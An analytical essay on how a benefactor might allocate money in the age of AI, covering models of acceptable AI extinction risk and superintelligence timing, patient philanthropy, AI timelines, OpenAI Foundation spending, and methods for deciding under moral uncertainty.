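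The factor of 36 depends on how far short of the best future we are likely to fall. MacAskill thinks that a world without poverty, disease or war might still be only a small fraction as good as the best one. Someone content with such a world might value it at 90% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would then add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future only 8, which reverses the ranking.

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest argument against his own view. He suggests preventing small groups from seizing power with AI, giving AI systems good values as well as making them obedient, and deciding carefully about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. It is hard to say how much $10 million would achieve in any of these areas. Even on his numbers, work on survival would come first if the same money solved a share of that problem more than 36 times as large.

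*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers another objection, that we should concentrate on aligning superintelligent AI and then let it solve everything else. This could make sense for designing institutions on other planets, but it makes less sense for preventing power grabs, because whoever controls the first such system could decide which problems it works on.

### Benefits that also raise risks

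Some AI benefits could come from the same systems that might cause a catastrophe. Jones models this as a choice about how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might end humanity. In his simplest model society should keep going until:

**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction**

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough for the left side to reach 10. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and society should never start. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

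How long to continue at a 1% risk depends on the same elasticity that appears in the Ramsey rule:

| Elasticity | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the elasticity of marginal utility is 1, welfare can keep rising without limit as people get richer, but if it is 2, welfare has a ceiling. Americans would then be at 6 on Jones's scale and could never get above 7, even with infinite wealth, so they should risk little to get there. The median expert in the survey by Drupp and colleagues chose an elasticity of 1. That value seems harmless when used to discount the future benefits of a bridge, but in Jones's model it implies accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction for the gains from AI. Jones finds some of the consequences of such a low elasticity unappealing.

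In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that would raise growth to 10%. With an elasticity of 2, it should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI would also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as income does, because a death prevented by a cancer drug and a death caused by a catastrophe are measured in the same units.

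In Jones's model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, much as longtermists would expect. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result depends on society having to choose between AI now and never. If society could wait ten years for safer AI, all but the first few generations might have the same long lives at much less risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best. Houlden (2024) extends his model in *'The AI Dilemma'* and, after a 2025 correction to the code, finds that a pause is optimal in some cases.

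In a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety can be justified without placing any value on future people. American estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death imply about $10 million per life. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth about $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

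### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the other side of the argument in Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*. It considers only people alive today and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. These people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − (40 ÷ 1,400), or about 97%.

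That claim concerns average lifespan, and few people would accept such a gamble. By the same arithmetic, a treatment that killed 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would be an improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Bostrom also considers versions in which later years count for less, or each extra year is worth less than the one before, and these usually favour somewhat more caution.

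His more useful model lets society wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe, but some people die before the launch. Take an initial risk of 50%. His formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves too little if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing before its full release. He thinks old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

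These waits are short partly because Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of people. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months. With the real death rate, it gives 11 years. That is probably too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed death rate.

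Counting future people would also change the answer. If superintelligence would have given 1,400 more years of life to each of the 62 million people who die during a one-year delay, the delay loses about 87 billion life-years. Existing people would have about 11 trillion life-years at stake, so the delay is worthwhile for them if it cuts the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. With 100 trillion life-years at stake, as in OUTBREAKS, a cut of less than 0.1 percentage points is enough.

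In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds abhorrent. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version expects people to quote it as such a case, although its calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but he also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes. The paper is most useful for showing that delay also harms people, but it can't show when to launch superintelligence because it deliberately leaves out everyone who would be born afterwards.

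### Favouring protective technologies

A benefactor may be able to avoid some of these trade-offs by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that we try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an idea now known as differential technology development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it further in a 2022 paper, which distinguishes between technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it.

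Suppose that a method for making new viruses will arrive in five years and a good defence in eight, and that each year between the two carries a 1% risk of disaster. Bringing the defence forward by two years cuts the total risk from about 3% to 1%, even if nobody delays the method. OUTBREAKS is a project of this kind.

Critics doubt that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company took an AI model they used to avoid toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. David Collingridge described a more general problem in 1980. Early on, we can still steer a technology but can't foresee its effects, and by the time we know them, the technology has become hard to change. Safety work can also speed up the development of the technology it is meant to make safe. Techniques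 for getting language models to follow instructions made them less likely to produce harmful text, but also turned them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted.

Slowing a technology down is harder than speeding one up, because if one developer stops, rivals can carry on. A benefactor with $10 million can't do much about that but can choose what to fund. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks would be hard to turn into weapons. An AI model that designs new proteins is a much less clear case, and a benefactor who wants its medical benefits could pay for security and controlled access as part of the same grant.

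### Near-term and long-term

People often describe these disputes as a disagreement between those who care about AI's near-term effects and those who care about its long-term ones. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that these labels combine four separate questions. One is whether to study today's AI or much more advanced systems. The others are how soon the effects will arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. The answers need not go together:

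| Project | AI it needs | When the gains arrive | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORECASTS | Today's | Within a year | Fairly high | Small gains for many people |
| DEMENTIA DATA | Today's and later systems | In 15 years | Low | Large gains for patients |
| HENS | Today's | Within a year | Moderate, apart from the hen's moral weight | Moderate gains for many animals |
| OUTBREAKS | Today's | From now into the far future | Very low | Possibly human survival |

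OUTBREAKS would use existing AI to look for diseases that could appear next month, but most of its value would come centuries from now. Work on today's AI can also have lasting effects, for example if a government builds a surveillance system that later governments keep.

Treating all four questions as one also hides why people disagree. Two funders might both turn OUTBREAKS down, one because she doubts it would cut the risk by as much as 1 in 100 million, and the other because he thinks people who don't exist have no claim on his money. Better evidence about detection systems could change only the first funder's mind.

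## When to spend, and how much to spend on learning

A benefactor who values a healthy year equally whenever it occurs still has to decide when to spend, because $10 million may buy more healthy years at one time than at another. In *AI Benefits Post 4*, O'Keefe compares this decision to a firm's choice between reinvesting profits and paying them out to shareholders.

Several things favour waiting. Invested money grows, and researchers learn more about which programmes work. AI also gets cheaper. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, AI work that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 next year.

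Other considerations favour spending now. Some problems compound, such as an outbreak that infects 100 people this week and 1,000 next month. The best opportunities may close because another funder takes them or a skilled team breaks up. A foundation's future trustees may not share its founders' values. The fortune may also shrink, especially if most of it is in one company's shares.

A simple rule puts the two sides together:

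**wait while the yearly gain from waiting > the yearly fall in the value of the opportunities**

Suppose a research project costs $10 million, including $2 million for AI, and each year of delay takes 10% off the value of its results because other researchers are catching up. Invested money earns 5% a year. After one year the AI costs about $150,000, so the whole project costs $8.15 million, and the funder's $10 million has grown to $10.5 million. That buys 29% more research, which outweighs the 10% loss. Waiting a second year would save almost nothing more on AI and buy only 7% more research, which is less than the 10% loss, so the funder should start after one year.

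The rule accounts only for the next year. If a large trial will report in three years, waiting three years may be worthwhile even though waiting one is not.

### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell thinks some donors should wait centuries before spending their money, a view he discusses in the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). American shares have returned over 7% a year for the past century. At 7%, $1 million becomes $868 million in 100 years, so anyone who prefers to spend it now needs a reason strong enough to outweigh that growth.

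Trammell also expects later donors to know more. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have funded bed nets against malaria, because the nets did not exist and doctors did not know about germs. And he thinks the present is unlikely to be the time when money does the most good, just as a person in need whom you pass on the street is probably not the one who could make the best use of your money.

He applied this even to COVID-19, advising patient donors in March 2020 to keep waiting. He reasoned that most of the damage would come within a few years, and that governments and less patient donors were willing to pay for such crises.

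Other people's impatience is important to Trammell's argument. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) and *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) examine what happens when patient and impatient funders support the same public good. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders do all the early spending and the patient ones do all the later spending. Impatient funders gain from moving first, because they can spend freely now and leave the later years to someone else. Laws that make foundations pay out a minimum each year would interfere with this division of labour. According to Forethought's profile *Philip Trammell*, his research led to the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

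A fund that has to last for centuries might not survive. If war, fraud or confiscation has a 3% chance of destroying it each year, its chance of lasting 100 years is less than 5%. The average gain is still 41-fold, but nearly all of it comes from the few funds that survive. A fund can also survive with its purpose intact and do harm. For example, the original charter of the Rhodes Scholarships limited them to white Christian men.

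The argument can also be applied to shorter periods. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* looks at cash for very poor people and assumes logarithmic utility:

**good done after waiting t years ÷ good done now = ((1 + r) ÷ (1 + g))ᵗ**

Here r is the return on investments and g is the growth of the recipients' income. Global shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years, and the income of the poorest tenth of people has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35. At those rates, a donor who waits ten years does 28% more good than one who gives now.

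Two changes raised in the comments on the post together remove this gain. A 1% yearly chance of losing the money lowers the return to about 4.2%. The second change is to use an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.59, as GiveWell sometimes does, instead of the 1 that logarithmic utility implies. A dollar then loses about 4.2% of its value to the recipients each year, which cancels the return.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion in cash to poor people who then invest it themselves at 7%. They would own just as much in 2126 as if the donor had kept and invested the money, and they could spend it sooner if they needed to. In practice, most would spend much of it on food, roofs or livestock. If someone chooses to mend a roof when they could have bought shares, that is some evidence that the roof does more good.

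Another objection to waiting is that the best charities may run out of room for more money. The reply in the same discussion is that GiveWell rated three charities at 5 to 10 times as good as giving cash in 2015, and seven at 5 to 15 times by 2018. But three years is a short record, and GiveWell found those charities because people funded its research and the charities were running programmes it could study. If every donor had waited, they would all have learned much less.

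### If powerful AI is close

Donors who expect AI to transform the economy soon face a very different calculation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

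Take a 50% chance, and suppose that AI of that kind would make the world so rich that a charitable dollar did only a tenth as much good. A donor who waits until the end of 2027 gains about 2.5% from investing, after allowing for growth in poor people's incomes. On average, though, each dollar keeps only 55% of its value:

1.025 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.56

Waiting therefore loses 44% of the good the money could have done. On these assumptions, waiting a year makes sense only if the chance of such AI arriving that year is below about 2.7%.

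Forecasts differ widely and change quickly. An earlier post, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. The political theorist Rob Reich, in the conversation published by Asterisk, spoke of a possible world of abundance in 10 or 20 years. These forecasts concern different events, but even for a single event, the arrival of the automated researcher, the AI Futures Project's methods give dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

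Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The November change came mainly from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. The forecasters inferred from this estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. A donor should probably not bet everything on one date, but almost all of these forecasts imply a yearly chance above 2.7%.

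The assumption that charity would lose nine-tenths of its value is easier to dispute. If AI overtook every expert in December 2027, a farmer living on $1,000 a year would still be poor in January. If a charitable dollar lost only a fifth of its value, a donor could reasonably wait as long as the yearly chance of such AI arriving was below 12%. The loss also depends on the cause. Money for making AI systems safe may be worth almost nothing once the dangerous period is over, while money for the rural poor could stay useful for years.

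Waiting to give also affects a donor who holds AI shares differently from one who holds an ordinary index fund. If AI shares rise tenfold in the same year that the good done by a charitable dollar falls by nine-tenths, the donor who holds them loses nothing by waiting.

### How fast the OpenAI Foundation should spend

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to give away $1 billion within a year and to build up its capacity as a funder (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). The next day David Manheim (2026) replied in *$1 billion is not enough* that it should spend tens of billions a year. A private foundation of its size would have to pay out 5% of its assets, or more than $7 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has no such minimum. Manheim considers three possible futures for OpenAI and thinks fast spending is right in all of them.

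If OpenAI keeps growing through ordinary improvements to its products, the foundation will gain money faster than it can give it away, so Manheim thinks it should spend much of the increase. Michael Townsend objected in the comments that this is when the foundation should wait. He suggested that many recipients would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. Manheim answered that if the fortune grew 100-fold, from $150 billion to $15 trillion, giving $20 billion a year along the way would use up only about 13% of it.

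The true cost is nearer 25% if the foundation pays at the start of each year, because it also loses the growth on what it gives away. It would have about $11.3 trillion at the end instead of $15 trillion. Manheim can still defend the spending, because $15 trillion would be much harder to spend well. Suppose each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good. The next dollar then does 100 times as much good in a year when the foundation spends $20 billion as in a year when it spends $2 trillion, which cancels out the 100-fold growth. On this assumption, the foundation should spend more if it spends only $1 billion now, and Townsend's growth rate supports Manheim's budget, though few people would count on a company growing 100-fold.

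If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, Manheim expects the foundation to become richer but irrelevant, since the technology would be ending poverty and curing cancer anyway. He would therefore plan to spend everything within a decade. Townsend thinks the foundation might then be holding "humanity's endowment". Who is right depends on who gets the new wealth. If it reaches poor countries through jobs and cheap goods, the foundation's later gifts will matter little. But if it stays with shareholders in California, the foundation may be one of the few owners obliged to share it.

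If OpenAI falters instead, the foundation would be better off having sold its shares while they were expensive. This is a strong argument for selling but a weak one for giving quickly, because the foundation could sell now, put the proceeds in an index fund and spend them over 20 years. Manheim says the foundation would keep the power to appoint the company's board as long as it held a special class of shares. He also argues that if sales could collapse the price, the company must be a bubble, but a very large seller can also push down the price of a sound company, at least for a while.

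Tobias Häberli raised the more practical problem that giving billions away well takes years to learn. Coefficient Giving directed over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first directed more than $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Häberli doesn't think $1 billion is a timid start for a new foundation, and would like it to set public targets, such as giving away 5% of its assets a year by 2028, which would be about $8.4 billion a year on assets of $167 billion. He also doubts that the whole board shares Sam Altman's belief that AI will soon transform the world.

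Manheim answers that the foundation can give through organisations that already know how. GiveWell's charities save a life for around $5,000, and he guesses that with ten times the money GiveWell could still find plenty of opportunities at $6,000. Each dollar would then save 17% fewer lives, a modest loss in exchange for starting years earlier. Berger notes in Asterisk that the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid were roughly $40 billion a year, so new donors could at least replace some of that money. He also calls setting up the equivalent of five Gates Foundations a really big challenge. Reich notes that rich donors want to be effective, to spend everything in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He too recommends giving through existing organisations.

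Manheim makes a good case that the foundation could spend several billion dollars a year now while it trains its own staff. The case for tens of billions is weaker, because nobody has shown that GiveWell, cash charities and others could use that much next year without getting much worse results.

### Paying to find out

A benefactor also has to decide how much to spend on proven programmes and how much on finding better ones. O'Keefe compares this with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player faces a row of slot machines, each with its own fixed chance of paying out. The player can learn those chances only by playing, and any coin spent testing another machine can't be spent on the one that looks best so far.

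Always playing the machine with the best record is a mistake, because one unlucky try can make the player abandon the best machine for ever. A common solution is to give each machine a bonus for being unfamiliar:

**score = average result so far + √(2 ln N ÷ n)**

N is the number of plays on all machines, n is the number on the machine being scored, and results run from 0 to 1. The player always chooses the highest score. Suppose a benefactor has funded bed nets in 100 districts with an average result of 0.6, and an AI tutor in 4 districts with an average of 0.5. The nets score 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90 and the tutor scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the next district gets the tutor. The bonus added to the tutor's average shrinks as more districts try it, so if it keeps doing worse than the nets, the money goes back to them.

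A single decision shows more clearly how much a test is worth. Suppose a new tool has a 30% chance of being four times as good as a proven one, and is otherwise worthless. The benefactor can back either tool, or spend a tenth of the budget on a pilot that settles the question and put the rest into whichever tool is better:

| Plan | Value, if the proven tool is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| Proven tool only | 1 |
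| New tool only | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Pilot, then the better tool | 0.9 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.71 |

The pilot helps because it could change the decision. Without it, the benefactor backs the new tool and gets nothing 70% of the time. The pilot would reveal those failures in advance, so the benefactor could back the proven tool instead. Economists call this gain the value of information, and here it is large enough that the pilot would be worth doing even if it used up 36% of the budget. But if the new tool were certain to be at least as good as the proven one, the pilot would waste money, because the benefactor would choose the new tool whatever the result.

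Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. If this one is right only 80% of the time, the plan is worth 1.42, which is still more than 1.2. Below about 65% accuracy, the benefactor should skip the pilot and back the new tool outright.

A published result is also a public good. If ten funders all face this choice, one pilot can improve every funder's decision, but each has a reason to let another pay for it. A large foundation that publishes its failures as well as its successes can therefore do more good than its own projects achieve directly.

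### Where the comparison with slot machines fails

Unlike someone playing a slot machine, a benefactor may wait years for a result. The pilot above is worth its cost only if the delay reduces the value of everything that follows by less than about 30%. Suppose the pilot takes a year, and there is a 50% chance that AI has by then cut the value of both tools to a tenth. The plan would then be worth 1.71 × 0.55, or 0.94, which is less than the benefactor would get by spending everything on the proven tool today. For DEMENTIA DATA, where the treatment would come in 15 years, the final result would arrive far too late to guide the next grant.

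Some experiments can also do lasting harm, whereas trying a slot machine risks only the coin. If a funder publishes an AI model for designing proteins and it turns out to help people make weapons, nobody can recall the copies. A farmer who follows a bad forecast may have to sell the family's land. In such cases the benefactor should weigh the possible harm as well as the expense of the test, and may need to start with a smaller or better-contained one.

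Unlike the machines, AI models also change while people are learning about them, so conclusions about last year's version may no longer apply.

### Why spread money without fearing risk

In the pilot example, a benefactor who cares only about the average result and can't run a test should put the whole budget into the new tool, because 1.2 is more than 1. This assumes the hundredth dollar does as much good as the first. Suppose instead that results rise with the square root of spending on each tool, so that four times the money does twice the good. With $10 million, the benefactor should put about $5.9 million into the new tool and $4.1 million into the proven one. This does 30% more good on average than putting everything into the new tool.

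This argument is much weaker for someone with $10,000 to give. A gift that small barely changes how much good the next dollar does in either programme, so the donor can reasonably give it all to the better one.

Learning is another reason for a large benefactor to fund several things at once. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation uses the first $1 billion of its $25 billion commitment to test how best to spend the rest. Even if those grants did no good directly, they would be worth making if they led the foundation to spend the other $24 billion 4.2% more effectively. But a foundation learns little from its grants unless it measures their results and is willing to stop funding the ones that fail.

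The value of learning falls as the time left to use it gets shorter. A gambler on the last play of the evening has no reason to try an unfamiliar machine unless it already looks the best. A foundation that expects to give for 20 years should fund many experiments early on. But if its board believes that AI will transform the world in 2027, it should mostly fund programmes that already work, plus any tests that will produce results within months.

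## Choosing when moral views conflict

Each of the four invented projects ranks first under a different reasonable moral view. DEMENTIA DATA ranks first if all living people count equally, FORECASTS if gains to the very poor count double, HENS if a year of a hen's welfare counts for about a third of a year of a person's, and OUTBREAKS if future people count. A benefactor can't work out which of these views is right by gathering more evidence about farming or dementia.

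Philosophers call it moral uncertainty when one person is unsure which moral view is right. In other cases, several people, such as a foundation's trustees, are each fairly sure of their views but disagree. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* notes that these closely related problems have produced very different research programmes, one in ethics and the other in political philosophy.

An uncertain person can put a probability on each moral view and has no reason to lie to herself about it. A board has no such probability. If three trustees out of ten think hens matter, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance they're right. Adding up what each trustee believes to be at stake also rewards exaggeration, since a trustee who wants money for hens could claim that one hen matters as much as ten people. A group also has to treat its members fairly, which isn't a concern when one person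 is weighing theories. Methods that use probabilities therefore suit a person choosing alone, while votes, bargains and shares of the budget suit a group. Philosophers have also applied the group methods to individual choices, with mixed success.

The table below lists invented credences for a lone benefactor. A credence is how likely she thinks a view is to be right. The other columns give healthy-year equivalents for $10 million, taken from the earlier comparisons.

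| View | Credence | FORECASTS | DEMENTIA DATA | HENS | OUTBREAKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people count equally | 40% | 5,700 | 10,000 | 0 | 3,200 |
| The poorest count double | 25% | 11,500 | 10,000 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Hens count too | 20% | 5,700 | 10,000 | 133,000 | 3,200 |
| Future people count too | 15% | 5,700 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest method, My Favourite Theory, is to pick the view with the highest credence and do what it recommends. Our benefactor thinks the most likely view is that living people count equally, so she funds DEMENTIA DATA.

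This ignores how much is at stake on the other views, which together have 60% of her credence. She would have to choose a project that was 1% better on her favourite view even if it was a hundred times worse on all the others.

The method's result also depends on how she divides up the views. Suppose she notices that her 40% covers two versions of the equal-weight view, one on which welfare consists of pleasure and one on which it consists of getting what you want. If she gives each version 20%, the most likely single view is now that the poorest count double, and she has to switch to FORECASTS. Yet both versions of the equal-weight view still rank DEMENTIA DATA first, and she has learned nothing new about the projects. If a board used the same rule, its largest faction would decide everything, even if it was a minority.

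### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue against My Favourite Theory and for a method that takes every view into account. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat it at book length. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a given moral view favours it, and the benefactor should pick the option with the highest average:

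**expected choiceworthiness = Σ (credence in a view × choiceworthiness on that view)**

This approach is attractive because it treats moral doubt the way sensible people treat doubt about facts. A driver who thinks there is a 5% chance that a child is standing behind a parked van slows down, even though she believes the road is clear. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that hens matter morally has a similar reason to buy eggs from better-treated hens if they cost the same.

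The four projects' averages are about 153,000 for OUTBREAKS, 26,600 for HENS, 10,000 for DEMENTIA DATA and 7,150 for FORECASTS. OUTBREAKS has by far the highest average, even though the benefactor is 85% sure that future people do not count.

She could be much surer than that. OUTBREAKS is worth 3,200 on every view that leaves out future people and 996,800 more on the view that includes them, so it beats DEMENTIA DATA when:

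**3,200 + 996,800 × credence > 10,000**

This holds once her credence that future people count passes about 0.7%. If the future held 100 times as many life-years, a credence of 1 in 15,000 would be enough.

A moral view on which the stakes are enormous can thus settle the choice even for someone who is nearly certain the view is wrong. This resembles the earlier worry about tiny probabilities, except that the small probability is now that a moral view is true, not that a project works. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that expected value has the same feature when only facts are in doubt, so the objection isn't specific to moral uncertainty. But someone who finds the result unacceptable could give up both uses. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) also criticises donors who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided,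 because they have in effect left themselves no realistic way to change their minds.

The other trouble is the unit. The table gives every figure in healthy human years, which looks harmless but isn't. A 2018 planning update from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, shows the problem with hens. The same reasoning applied to HENS goes as follows:

- Measured in human years, a hen-year is worth 0.332 if hens count and 0 if they don't. With a 20% credence that they count, the average is 0.066, and HENS is worth 26,600 human years.
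- Measured in hen-years, a human year is worth about 3 if hens count and some vast number, say a million, if they don't. The average is about 800,000 hen-years. HENS produces 400,000 hen-years, so it is worth half of one human year.

The benefactor holds the same beliefs in both calculations, except for the figure of a million, which stands in for "far more than any number of hens". Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the update, found the first calculation more intuitive because more seems to be at stake in the world if animals matter, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

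One proposed remedy, variance normalisation, rescales each view's numbers so that they are equally spread out across the options, then averages them. With our benefactor's credences, this rule ranks DEMENTIA DATA first, and OUTBREAKS would need a credence of about 37% in counting future people to overtake it, instead of 0.7%. But the rescaling also removes real differences in stakes, which is odd because far more depends on the choice if future people count than if they don't. Adding a fifth project that nobody wants can also change how spread out the numbers are, and so change the winner.

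Some moral views don't assign numerical weights. For example, the belief that lying is simply forbidden includes no figure for how many healthy years of life a lie is worth.

### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks the view is to be correct. The delegates then debate, make deals and vote. He called this a metaphor and admitted that it left much unspecified. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and favoured a rule called proportional chances voting. An option with 40% of the votes gets a 40% chance of winning, so even a majority has a reason to negotiate with everyone else.

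If our benefactor's delegates made no deals, the parliament would have a 40% chance of picking DEMENTIA DATA, 25% for FORECASTS, 20% for HENS and 15% for OUTBREAKS. Many people would object to allocating $10 million by lottery.

Deals are easier to see if the delegates control money instead of votes. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) examines an arrangement in which each delegate gets a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in its view, and can then bargain with the others. The delegate for equal weight would put $4 million into DEMENTIA DATA, and the delegate for future people would put $1.5 million into OUTBREAKS. The example assumes that a tenth of a project's cost buys a tenth of its benefit.

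Now suppose engineers could redesign OUTBREAKS to track ordinary diseases such as cholera as well. For the full $10 million, the new version would be worth 8,000 healthy years to living people instead of 3,200. But it would be slightly worse at catching the rare diseases that might end humanity, so its value with future people included would fall from 1,000,000 to 900,000. The delegate for future people has no reason to accept the redesign, and the delegate for equal weight would still rather fund DEMENTIA DATA. So they strike a deal, in which one accepts the redesign and the other moves $1 million to OUTBREAKS:

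| | No deal | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| DEMENTIA DATA | $4 million | $3 million |
| OUTBREAKS | $1.5 million | $2.5 million, redesigned |
| Healthy years, counting living people | 4,480 | 5,000 |
| Healthy years, counting future people too | 154,000 | 228,000 |

Both delegates do better by their own standards, and neither had to persuade the other. The other two delegates also gain, because they too care about living people.

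Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the story with a formula. They use a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics, which picks the option that makes this product as large as possible:

**(first delegate's gain)^(first credence) × (second delegate's gain)^(second credence) × …**

A delegate's gain from an option is how much better it is for that delegate than the outcome if the talks fail. Multiplying one delegate's figures by a thousand multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the same option wins. Nobody has to compare hens with future people in a common unit, and a delegate can't dominate just by using large numbers.

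If the $10 million would go unspent without an agreement, the formula gives 64% to DEMENTIA DATA, 21% to OUTBREAKS, 15% to HENS and nothing to FORECASTS. FORECASTS gets nothing because the delegate who counts the poorest double values DEMENTIA DATA almost as highly, and so gives up little by joining the majority.

But suppose that if the talks fail, each delegate spends their own share. The split is then 40% for DEMENTIA DATA, 25% for FORECASTS, 20% for HENS and 15% for OUTBREAKS, and it stays there because, without a redesign, moving money can't help one delegate without hurting another. So FORECASTS gets either a quarter of the money or none, depending on what would happen if the talks failed. A real board can find that out, perhaps by reading its bylaws, but it isn't clear that the question has an answer when one person is weighing her own conflicting moral views.

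Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the result can change when the delegates bargain over all their present and future decisions at once instead of one at a time. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which method is better, at least when maximising expected choiceworthiness uses exchange rates set by something like variance normalisation.

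### Dividing the budget among worldviews

Large funders have mostly used less formal methods. Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind each of several worldviews, an approach it called worldview diversification. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a debatable set of beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The set can include moral values, factual beliefs and beliefs about what counts as good evidence.

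He began with the case against it. In 2016 his organisation estimated that each dollar spent pressing companies to stop caging hens spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, while GiveWell's top charity saved a year of human life for about $100. The hen campaigns therefore produced 10,000 times as many years per dollar. The two would be equally good only if a hen-year counted for almost exactly one ten-thousandth of a human year, which would be unlikely. So one kind of giving is probably far better than the other, and a funder who doesn't mind risk could give all its money to whichever it thinks is better.

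Karnofsky's first reason for spreading the money anyway is diminishing returns. He guessed that in many causes, ten times the money would do only twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and giving under one of them is five times as good as under each of the others. Funding all ten equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best achieves only 2 × 5 = 10. But concentrating wins once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when the gap is that large, and it can be much larger. In his hen example, the campaigns were 100 times as good if a hen-year counts for even a hundredth of a human year.

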